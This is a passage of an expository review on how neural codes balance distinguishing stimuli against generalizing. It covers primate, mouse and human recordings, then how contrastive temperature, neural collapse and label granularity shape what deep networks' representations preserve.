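In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues used this kind of count to estimate dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for following rules. They used recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The monkeys then had to recognize the sequence on some trials and reproduce it with eye movements on others. Twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

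Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality was close to its maximum. This depended on neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, whose response to one variable depends on the value of another. Dimensionality fell on trials that ended in errors, although a decoder could still identify the objects the monkey had seen. The errors therefore seemed to be associated with a loss of information about combinations of variables.

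### Measuring distinctions and generalization separately

A high-dimensional code may still be useless for generalization. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two measures. The first, shattering dimensionality, is the average accuracy of linear decoders over every way of dividing the experimental conditions into two equal groups. For each division, the researchers train a decoder to tell the groups apart and test it on other trials from the same conditions. Chance accuracy is 0.5. Four conditions can be divided in three ways, and eight in 35.

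The second measure, cross-condition generalization performance, tests the decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on. For example, a decoder that has learned to tell red from green using only morning trials is tested on evening trials. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" if its decoder generalizes better than it would with randomly placed codes.

A small calculation shows how the two measures are related. Let x be +1 for red and −1 for green, let y be +1 for morning and −1 for evening, and give each situation the code

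(x, y, cxy),

where c is the strength of the interaction between color and time. If c = 0, the codes form a square. If c = 1, all four are equally far apart, much like random codes in a large population.

A decoder trained on color in the morning reads activity along the direction (1, 0, c), while the best direction for the evening is (1, 0, −c). For evening codes its output is therefore 1 − c² for red and c² − 1 for green. If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the decoder is right with probability

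Φ((1 − c²)/(σ√(1 + c²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A decoder for the exclusive-or rule is right with probability Φ(c/σ). The table gives both for two levels of noise.

| Interaction c | Color in the evening, σ = 0.3 | Exclusive-or, σ = 0.3 | Color in the evening, σ = 1 | Exclusive-or, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | >99.9% | 50% | 84% | 50% |
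| 0.5 | 99% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 99% | 66% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | >99.9% | 50% | 84% |

With little noise, a moderate interaction gives nearly the best score on both tasks, and holding total activity constant as c grows hardly changes this. With more noise, any improvement on one task substantially lowers the score on the other. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that many distortions of a square allow high scores on both measures, and concluded that the trade-off between them "is not necessary".

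Principal component analysis, another way to estimate dimensionality, can give a different answer. It finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. At c = 0.5, the interaction accounts for only 11% of the variance across the four codes, so an analysis of the largest components might describe the code as two-dimensional. But a readout can still use the small third dimension to follow the exclusive-or rule if there is little noise along it.

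### A context that monkeys had to infer

Bernardi and colleagues applied their measures to two monkeys that saw one of four images on each trial and then either released a button or kept holding it. The correct response earned a reward for two of the images, and for the other two it only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. The correct response to each image changed without warning after every 50 to 70 trials, creating two contexts with different rules that the monkeys could not see directly. Once they had experienced the new rules with one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change.

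The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before an image appeared, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral area and 0.74 in the cingulate. Decoders for the context and the previous trial's reward generalized across conditions in all three areas. Decoders for the previous action generalized only in the prefrontal areas, although the hippocampus carried that information too.

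Bernardi and colleagues checked whether a simpler geometry could explain these results. They placed artificial codes for the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides to reproduce the generalization they had measured. In every simulation, the box had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings. The neurons' code therefore had extra dimensions, which allowed more distinctions without preventing generalization.

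Within a trial, the balance changed after an image appeared. Shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral area, a decoder could still identify the context with about 90% accuracy, but it no longer generalized across conditions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were combining context with the image's identity to choose a response, but the choice happened too quickly to test this directly.

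Cross-condition generalization for context was worse on error trials, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, but this drop was not significant and had about three times as much uncertainty as the drop in generalization. Errors were therefore associated with weaker generalization, but the data do not establish that generalization fell more than ordinary decoding did.

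The measure is also a proxy for a behavioral test that the experiment did not include. Although the conditions were new to the decoder, the monkeys had seen all of them many times. Because most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, the analysis largely left out noise that neurons share.

### Smoothness in the visual cortex

An experiment with four or eight conditions can reveal only a few dimensions. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice while showing them 2,800 natural images, each twice. To separate responses to the images from noise, they measured only the variance that repeated between the two showings. The variance of the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n.

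This decline is slow. If it continued through 1,000 dimensions, the first ten would account for 39% of the variance, compared with 94% if variance fell as 1/n². The same decline appeared with images altered to remove the similar decline in variance across their own components.

They proved that if variance fell any more slowly, the code could not be smooth, so tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in activity. Hues on a circle illustrate why. Suppose a code has pairs of components that vary as the sine and cosine of k times the hue angle, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the variance of pair k is proportional to k^−α. For a small change of hue δ, the squared distance between the two codes is proportional to

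δ²·Σ k²·k^−α.

The factor k² appears because components with higher k vary faster with hue. The sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. If α = 4, hues one degree apart are 1.1% as far apart in the code as opposite hues, and hues a hundredth of a degree apart are 0.011% as far apart. If α = 2, these figures are 10.5% and 1.05%, so dividing the hue difference by a hundred reduces the distance only tenfold.

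Suppose the stimuli vary in d dimensions instead of one. The number of components with frequencies up to k then grows as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The terms of the sum become n^(2/d − α), and the sum is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/d.

The limit is close to 1 for natural images because they vary in very many ways. The theory also predicts a faster decline for simpler sets of stimuli, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in further experiments.

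In Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019), Stringer compared a code that is not smooth to the coastline of England, which changes direction sharply over short distances. Stringer said that if one pixel of an image changes, "you don't want your representation to totally change". The 1/n decline would therefore give a code as many dimensions as possible while letting similar images produce similar activity.

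Later work has challenged both the measurement and its interpretation. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses new statistical methods for noisy recordings with more neurons than trials. It reports that variance in the mouse visual cortex falls with one exponent across the early components and more steeply across later ones, so the code has substantially fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues concluded. The leading components also represent visual features far more reliably than single neurons do.

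Evidence from other species varies in quality. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes a power law that spans nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions and is shared between people. That study used fMRI, so its exponent is not directly comparable with one from single neurons.

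Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, used Fisher information to prove that a large population can represent stimuli accurately even when its activity is extremely sensitive to small changes. This weakens the argument that a code must be smooth to withstand noise. In their account, the 1/n decline is the best balance between accuracy and energy use. However, Fisher information does not measure generalization, and a learner may still benefit from a smooth code if similar images usually require similar responses.

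### Learning an exclusive-or rule from the beginning

Most recordings from the prefrontal cortex start after months of training, so they cannot show how the code developed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques from their first session with a new rule. On each trial a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. The square or diamond could also be wide or narrow, but its width did not affect the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen.

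Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the first experiment, 146 in one monkey and 230 in the other, and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. As training went on, the monkeys increasingly ended unrewarded trials early by looking away. They came to do this less well when the color had changed since the previous trial than when it had not, but a change of shape had no such effect. This suggests that they used color as a context for interpreting shape rather than simply memorizing the four combinations.

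To describe the code, the researchers modeled each neuron's firing rate as

β₁·color + β₂·shape + β₃·(color × shape),

plus noise. The three coefficients place the neuron at a point in a three-dimensional space. Wójcik and colleagues compared the recorded neurons with two idealized populations. In the random one, the coefficients are independent and equally variable, so a linear readout can recover color, shape and the exclusive-or. In the minimal one, only β₃ varies, so a readout can recover nothing except the variable that predicts reward.

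Wójcik and colleagues proved that the minimal code gives the most accurate readout for a given amount of activity. For example, if a random code divides its variance equally among the three variables, devoting all of it to the exclusive-or makes that signal √3 times as strong, which would reduce an error rate of 16% to 4%. Wójcik and colleagues also found that artificial networks developed the minimal code when trained with a strong penalty on activity, but kept random mixtures when trained without it.

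In the monkeys, the neurons' selectivity did not differ significantly from that of the random population at the first stage. By the fourth stage, it had moved significantly toward that of the minimal population. The table summarizes the other changes.

| Measure | Change from first to fourth stage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of color | Fell | 0.029 |
| Decoding of shape | Fell | <0.001 |
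| Decoding of width | Fell | 0.032 |
| Decoding of the exclusive-or | No significant change | 0.813 |
| Average decoding over all 35 divisions | Fell | 0.01 |
| Variance along the first principal component | Rose from 47% to 58% | <0.05 |

The decoder for the exclusive-or also generalized much better across the other variables by the end. But a neuron that signaled an expected reward, or preparation to drink it, would have produced the same result. Wójcik and colleagues therefore analyzed existing data from four other monkeys. These monkeys had learned to report whether two shapes matched, and correct answers of either kind were rewarded. Their prefrontal activity also moved toward a minimal code after learning.

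In the main experiment, the researchers moved the electrodes at least 62.5 micrometers deeper before each session to find new cells, so they did not follow individual neurons across sessions, and the later stages sampled deeper tissue. Depth is unlikely to explain the whole progression toward a minimal code, because a similar progression occurred when the monkeys learned a second set of colors.

### Aligning old and new stimuli

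In the second experiment, pink and khaki played the same roles as blue and green, and trials with old and new colors were mixed at random. The monkeys began to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials sooner with the new colors than with the first set. The researchers recorded 356 neurons and focused on the period before the shape appeared, when the monkeys knew the context but could not yet predict the reward.

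At first, the neurons strongly distinguished old colors from new ones, perhaps because the new ones were unfamiliar. Their selectivity then came to resemble that of the random population, and later moved toward a minimal code for context. The color set became harder to decode (p < 0.001), while decoding of context stayed about the same.

Meanwhile, the codes for the two sets became aligned. Wójcik and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron distinguished the two contexts with the old colors and with the new ones. The correlation between these measures across neurons rose from −0.15 (not significant) to 0.37, and the corresponding correlation for shape rose from 0.15 to 0.48. A decoder trained to identify the context from one set of colors became better at identifying it from the other (p = 0.023). By the end, it did about as well on the untrained set as a decoder trained on that set.

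Transfer can be this good with a correlation of only 0.37 because noise in the estimate for each neuron reduces the correlation, and a decoder combines information from the whole population. Context was equally easy to decode before and after learning, so its improved generalization cannot have come simply from a stronger signal.

The codes for the exclusive-or, by contrast, were already aligned across the two sets at the first stage, and learning did not improve them further. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the familiar shapes, which were the same in both sets. A general signal of expected reward could also have contributed.

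The monkeys' prefrontal cortex lost information about irrelevant features, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys became worse at distinguishing those features. Visual areas may have kept separate codes for wide and narrow shapes even as the prefrontal cortex represented the difference less clearly.

### Why dimensionality sometimes rises with performance

These results appear to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found higher dimensionality on correct trials than on errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from training. Their monkeys started with the complete task and practiced it for about five weeks. In many other studies, experimenters teach a complex task in parts or present different rules in separate blocks. A feature that is irrelevant in one block may matter in the next, so it is useful to keep representing it. In the exclusive-or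 experiment, width was never relevant.

The tasks also required different amounts of information. After learning the exclusive-or rule, a monkey needs only one distinction to predict the reward. To reproduce a sequence of two objects, a monkey must remember both objects and their order, so a one-dimensional code would cause errors. Wójcik and colleagues expect the prefrontal cortex to keep a high-dimensional code when an animal has to switch among several conflicting tasks.

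Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials in trained monkeys, while Wójcik and colleagues compared early and late sessions. Dimensionality could therefore fall over weeks of training and still be higher on a trained animal's correct trials than on its incorrect ones.

The dimensionality of a cortical code can also change within a single trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first represented each number in detail, along with its order, and then represented the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers. A decoder for "same" or "different" generalized to new pairs of numbers. The population could therefore keep the numbers distinct during the comparison and generalize across them after the decision.

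### Tracking oneself, others and the point of gaze

Someone playing tag has to keep track of several people without confusing them. But if one slips on a muddy patch, the others can infer that they should avoid it too. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, studied this problem in 21 patients with electrodes in the hippocampus. The patients used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing prey across a screen. Five patients played a version in which a predator also chased their avatar.

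Of the 726 recorded neurons, 29.5% responded to the patient's own position on the screen, 26.3% to the position of the prey the patient chose to chase, and 19.0% to the position of the other prey. Many neurons responded to more than one of these positions, but the population encoded them largely separately. The ten components that explained 70.7% of the variance in the code for the patient's own position explained only 12.4% of the variance in the code for the chosen prey's position.

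Chericoni and colleagues then trained a decoder to tell whether one agent was on the left or right side of the screen and tested it on another agent. They also used gaze, which they tracked in six patients.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own position | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Own position | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Own position | 0.79 |
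| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

The transfer from the patient's own position to the chosen prey is good evidence that the two codes share a direction, even though they are mostly separate. The accuracy of 0.32 for the unchosen prey is far below chance, which Chericoni and colleagues regard as generalization along a reversed axis. However, a fixed readout would put the unchosen prey on the wrong side 68% of the time, so to use this relationship the brain would have to know which prey was unchosen and reverse the answer.

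Correlated movements might explain part of the pattern. A patient chasing a prey is often on the same side of the screen as it, so a neuron that responds only to the patient's own position would also tend to fire differently depending on where that prey is. The unchosen prey may more often be on the opposite side. To estimate what each neuron responded to, the researchers used a statistical model that can separate correlated positions, but the decoders used firing rates for different parts of the screen, which could still reflect these correlations.

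### When one population can serve both demands

Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, found a clearer example of one neural population supporting both identification and generalization. They recorded neurons while pairs of macaques freely looked at each other's faces or at an object. In the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, one direction of activity represented what the monkey was looking at and another represented how socially engaged it was. The angle between these directions was 85 degrees in the amygdala and 88 degrees in the cingulate. In both areas, decoders for each variable generalized, and combinations of the two variables remained separable. In two other prefrontal areas, the decoder for only one variable generalized.

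Different brain areas can also specialize in identifying or generalizing. Samborska and colleagues trained mice on problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex generalized across the problems, whereas those in the hippocampus were more specific to each one. But Bernardi and colleagues found high scores on both measures within each area they recorded, so this specialization is not always necessary.

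How easily one population can combine the two abilities depends on how many variables it represents. The four-situation example can be extended to n two-valued variables, with a separate dimension for every interaction among them. Each variable has a strength of 1, each interaction has a strength of 0.5, and σ is 0.3. A decoder for one variable is trained on a single pair of stimuli that differ only in that variable. When tested on another such pair, it is right 99% of the time with two variables, 97% with three, 87% with five and 59% with ten.

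Generalization gets worse because the two training stimuli also differ in every interaction that involves the trained variable. With ten variables there are 511 of these interactions, and each adds noise to the decoder. More varied training solves the problem because the interactions cancel when the decoder averages over many pairs. Training on all the stimuli that share one value of a second variable gives 99% accuracy on the remaining half, even with ten variables.

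The recordings that most clearly show both abilities involved only two or three binary variables, for which the calculation predicts little conflict when noise is low. In a richer environment, an animal that represented every combination would need many more examples before it could generalize. It could learn faster by representing only the combinations its tasks require, as the macaques' prefrontal cortex increasingly did while they learned the exclusive-or rule.

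## How training objectives set the balance in deep networks, 2018 to 2026

As the macaques learned the exclusive-or rule, their prefrontal cortex lost information about features that did not help to predict a reward. Something similar happens in deep networks, which train to minimize an objective, or loss function, a number that measures how badly the network performs a chosen task. A difference between two images tends to survive in the network's representations of them if it helps to lower that number, and may disappear if it does not.

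Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of training on images. Training a network to tell each image from every other can push related images too far apart. Training it to sort images into labeled classes can make members of a class nearly indistinguishable.

### Telling every image from every other

Instance discrimination, as in the 2018 method described earlier, treats every training image as its own class. To give each class more than one example, researchers randomly alter the images, such as by cropping, flipping or recoloring them. The network learns to give versions of the same image similar codes and different images dissimilar ones.

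The usual objective is the contrastive loss. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, write it for image i as

L_i = −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / [exp(s_ii/τ) + Σ exp(s_ik/τ)] ), summed over every k other than i.

Here s_ii is the overlap between the codes of two versions of image i, s_ik is the overlap with a different image k, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of matching image i with its second version. The task is therefore a form of identification, with exp(s/τ) as the similarity function. A low temperature makes that function steep.

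Training reduces the overlap with wrong matches, and it pushes hardest on those that overlap most. The push on a wrong match j is proportional to exp(s_ij/τ), where s_ij is the overlap and τ is the temperature. A wrong match with an overlap of 0.9 therefore gets exp(0.8/τ) times as strong a push as one with an overlap of 0.1. This ratio is about 92,000 at a temperature of 0.07, but only about 5 at 0.5.

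At a low temperature, the loss pushes an image away from almost nothing but its nearest neighbors. Many of these show the same kind of thing, and pushing them away removes a similarity that a later task might need. Wang and Liu point out that the loss stays the same if two images, along with all their altered versions, exchange codes. It therefore cannot favor a code that places a dog near other dogs over one that places it among trucks. Networks trained this way still learn such similarities to some extent, which Wang and Liu attribute to the heavy alterations and to the way convolutional networks process images.

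### The uniformity-tolerance dilemma

Wang and Liu trained networks without labels at several temperatures τ, then froze the codes and trained a linear readout to classify the images. The table gives the ratio exp(0.8/τ) and their results for ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Their measure of spread is higher when the codes cover the available space more evenly.

| Temperature | Push at overlap 0.9 relative to 0.1 | Spread of all codes | Average overlap within a class | Readout accuracy |
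|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92,000 | 3.92 | 0.09 | 71.5% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 3.69 | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 0.46 | 63.6% |

As the temperature rises, codes for images of the same class become more alike, but all the codes also crowd together. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Evenly spread codes (uniformity) are easier to separate, but related images also need somewhat similar codes (tolerance). The best temperature was 0.2 or 0.3 on all four image collections they used. At the temperature's lower limit, where only the nearest wrong match counts, the network learned nothing useful.

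Changing the loss can ease the dilemma. Wang and Liu also trained networks with a loss that used only the nearest few percent of wrong matches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this raised accuracy at a temperature of 1.0 from 82.2% to 84.2%, although the average overlap within a class was only 0.03. With the ordinary loss, accuracy was 79.8% when the overlap was 0.04. Overlap within a class therefore does not determine how well a code generalizes, since the overlap between classes matters too. On ImageNet-100, the modified loss did no better than the ordinary loss at its best temperature.

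The result also depends on which pairs count as matches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which used the contrastive loss to learn to match images with captions. CLIP's similarity judgments were a poor guide to near-duplicate images, so the researchers used the same loss to train a second network to match each image with an altered copy of itself. That network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training task.

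### Setting the temperature

Many later methods vary the temperature instead of using one compromise value. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes it adaptive. *Learning Time-Series Representations by Hierarchical Uniformity-Tolerance Latent Balancing* (2025) raises and lowers it in cycles. *TeMo* (2026) sets it separately for each pair, low for dissimilar pairs and high for similar ones. TeMo starts with a low temperature for all pairs, because adjusting it before the codes had spread out hurt performance.

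CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes. This does not guarantee a good compromise between identification and generalization, because once every image overlaps more with its own caption than with any other, lowering the temperature always lowers the loss, whether or not it helps with later tasks. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) reports that learned temperatures converged toward zero on real data, but takes this as partial evidence that a code can make matching pairs as similar as possible without losing information they share.

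The effect of temperature depends on how the rest of the system uses the code. *TractoGraphVLM* (2026), a model that links bundles of nerve fibers in brain scans to text, performed best overall at a temperature of 0.07. At 0.04 it classified bundles equally well but was worse at retrieving matches and answering questions, and at 0.12 it was worse at classifying bundles and answering questions. In *Learning by Shifting* (2026), which concerns time series, the accuracy of a linear readout changed by less than half a percentage point between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Higher temperatures preserved more of the code's local structure, which improved searches for the nearest example. Distortions in the code can cause errors in such a search without affecting a linear readout.

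### Training on class labels

Training with class labels does not push members of a class apart, but it may erase the differences between them. All members share a label, so the network can keep lowering its loss by moving their codes closer to the direction that represents the class. The end point is the neural collapse described earlier, in which each class shrinks to a single point.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure collapse between two classes by

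V = (v₁ + v₂)/(2d²),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the codes within each class and d is the distance between the class means. V approaches zero as the classes collapse.

Many networks stop well short of this point. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites ratios of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a difficult set of photographs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training on two image and two text datasets, and training more than three times as long still did not produce full collapse.

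### When class separation harms transfer

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained one type of network with nine objectives to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They then froze the codes and trained linear readouts on eight other image collections. They measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images in the same class to the average distance between any two images, where distance is 1 minus overlap. The table shows four of the nine objectives, with accuracy on new tasks in the last three columns.

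| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models | Bird species | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard choice) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 55.4% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 53.6% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 45.4% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 21.8% | 84.7% |

The standard objective gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the most useful codes for most other tasks. Across objectives, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Codes with greater class separation also tended to be sparser. About 93% of units in the final code were active with the standard objective, compared with fewer than 25% with cosine softmax or squared error.

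Pet breeds are a partial exception, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. In another test, Kornblith and colleagues trained new readouts for the original 1,000 classes on 40,000 images, and codes with greater separation did better. They concluded that such codes are "overfit" to the training classes, not to the training images.

Cosine softmax allows a more direct test because a single parameter controls the amount of separation. The score for each class is the overlap between the image's code and a vector representing the class, divided by a temperature τ. Suppose a code has overlap s with the vector for the right class and none with the other 999. The network then gives the right class a probability of 99% when s = 11.5τ. At a temperature of 0.01, s need only be 0.12, so the class takes up about 1% of the code's squared length and the rest can describe the individual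 image. At 0.08, s must be 0.92, and the class takes up 85%.

As this calculation suggests, Kornblith and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.24 to 0.77 and reduced accuracy on car models from 63% to 26%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but nearly all of that gain had occurred by a temperature of 0.03, when accuracy on car models was still 52%.

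The network still had the information to tell car models apart. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network for each new task, networks first trained with squared error reached 91.4% accuracy on car models, and those first trained with the standard objective reached 91.3%. The choice of objective had mainly affected the last few layers. Class separation therefore mostly harms systems that use the network's final representation without retraining the network.

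### When collapse helps

Galanti and colleagues reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They proved that if a network collapses many training classes, it should also tend to collapse new classes, provided that both come from the same distribution of classes and the network keeps their means apart. A simple readout can then classify new images from a few examples by choosing the class with the nearest mean. Its error is at most

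16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n),

where k is the number of new classes and n is the number of examples of each. With two classes, five examples of each and V = 0.01, the limit is 19%. At V = 0.1 it exceeds 100% and gives no information.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, then tested them on tasks with five new classes and only a few examples of each. With more training classes, the new classes collapsed more strongly and accuracy improved, while the training classes collapsed less.

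This result removes most of the apparent contradiction. Kornblith and colleagues measured collapse among the training classes, while Galanti and colleagues made a prediction about collapse among new classes. In both studies, codes transferred better when the training classes had collapsed less. A fully collapsed code for five classes varies in only four directions, so any new distinction has to fit into those four, while a collapsed code for 60 classes varies in 59. Adding classes forces a network to keep more distinctions, whereas changing the loss for a fixed set of classes can make it discard more of them.

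Training on more classes does not guarantee that a network can separate new ones, because these may need distinctions that none of the training classes required. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed this in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, using a two-layer network after a single training step. With two training classes, the trained part of the code depends on an input x only through its dot product with β, the input direction that separates those classes. As two new classes align more strongly with β, they become easier to separate if they are on opposite sides of the boundary and harder if they are on the same side. A network trained on cats and dogs might then separate lynxes from wolves but merge wolves with foxes.

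Yoo and colleagues found that adding related training classes helped networks correctly group real photographs of new classes, while adding unrelated ones did not. This matches the results for a single training step, even though a single step is very different from fully training a deep network.

### Collapse in the directions that matter

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* measures collapse only along the directions that separate classes. It divides the variance of a class along the line between two class means by the squared distance between those means. In four methods of training without labels, this ratio fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13. The corresponding ratio for variance in all directions fell only modestly.

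The total variance within a class can be much larger than its variance along the line between class means. Suppose two class means are 1 apart and the members of each class vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 200 directions. The total variance of a class is then 2, twice the squared distance between the means, so by the usual measure the classes have not collapsed at all. But the variance along the line between the means is only 0.01, so a readout that uses both means almost never confuses the classes. The other 199 directions can carry information about individual images.

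That extra variation causes errors when examples are scarce. A readout that uses one example of each class instead of the class mean makes errors about 4% of the time, but it would make almost none if the variation in the other 199 directions vanished. Full collapse of the new classes is therefore most useful to a learner that has very few examples and never has to distinguish individuals.

The same paper proves that directional collapse keeps the directions for unrelated distinctions apart. Suppose color and shape independently divide a set of images into two equal classes each, and the distance between the class means is the same for both. If the directional measure is 1/32 for both, the directions for color and shape must be at least 69 degrees apart. In artificial images that varied in color, background, shape and size, the directions for different features became nearly perpendicular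 during training. The same code can then be used to classify the images in several ways with little interference.

Some researchers deliberately limit collapse. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that preventing some collapse during initial training improved transfer. The 2026 paper's method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a separate stage that starts collapsing the codes for the new task but stops early.

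Another solution is to use separate layers for transfer learning and for detecting images that belong to none of the classes a network knows. Collapse helps with detection because unfamiliar images are less likely to fall inside tight clusters. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* therefore adds a loss term that keeps codes apart in one layer, and follows that layer with fixed layers that encourage collapse. The table gives results for one convolutional network, averaged over eight collections of new images. The last column shows how many unfamiliar images the network accepted as familiar when its threshold let through 95% of familiar ones.

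| Code | Error in classifying new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50% | 95% |
| Modified network, less collapsed layer | 42% | 88% |
| Modified network, more collapsed layer | 66% | 65% |

The modified network did better than the ordinary one on both tasks by using each layer for the task it suits. However, the improvement on new classes depended on another change. With batch normalization, a common technique, the modified network's error on new classes was 52%. In a small vision transformer, the method improved the detection of unfamiliar images but barely changed performance on new classes.

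### Finer labels

The choice of labels also affects which differences a network's representations preserve. Hong, Cui and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, whose thousands of classes form a hierarchy, using labels from different levels of that hierarchy (*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, 2023). They then retrained each network on the smaller set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The finest labels gave the best results. When they merged the original classes into about 1,000 broader ones, the network did hardly any better than one trained only on the smaller set, even though it had seen about ten times as many images.

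Hong and colleagues explain why finer labels can help a network classify broader categories by considering how often it encounters each feature. If a collection contains 20 equally common breeds of dog, a feature that all dogs share appears 20 times as often as a feature unique to one breed. A network that only has to separate dogs from cats quickly learns the shared feature. It can then classify most training images correctly, so little error remains to teach it the breed features. It may later fail on a picture in which the shared feature is hidden, even though the breed features would have identified the animal as a dog. Training with breed labels forces the network to learn both kinds of feature.

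In this case, training on finer discriminations improves generalization to broader classes. The effect also remained after retraining the whole network, unlike the differences between objectives that Kornblith and colleagues studied. But in further experiments with photographs of plants and animals, Hong and colleagues found that the effect requires labels that form a meaningful hierarchy and align well with the distinctions in the later task.

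Transfer in the other direction, from broad training labels to fine distinctions, is harder because the representations of a broad class's members may already have merged. *Grafit* (2020) reduced this problem by combining a classifier for the broad classes with codes for individual images, and improved accuracy on every such task it examined. Yoo and colleagues note that more recent systems instead increase the number of training classes, sometimes by inventing artificial ones. One such system, from 2023, drew a very large number of classes from a collection of captioned images and achieved the best results of its time at grouping images of unseen classes.

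### Different images with nearly the same code

Captions leave out many details. The caption of a photograph may mention a dog on a lawn but not which way the dog is facing, so that detail does not help CLIP match the photograph to its caption. The other images in training also rarely differ from the photograph in that detail alone. The contrastive loss therefore does little to make CLIP encode it.

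*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of images whose overlap was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog was facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Vision-language models received credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing.

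Those scores describe models from 2023, but the study also traced some of the errors to the image code. In a related test of matching images with descriptions, the original CLIP got 19% of pairs right, and a similar model with about 12 times as many parameters got 33%. Larger models and more data helped with only two of nine kinds of detail (color and appearance, and state or condition). Two language models that received their visual input from CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) builds its test in the same way, using pairs with an average CLIP overlap of 0.95 that differ in a detail the answer depends on, and applies it to newer models such as Qwen3-VL.

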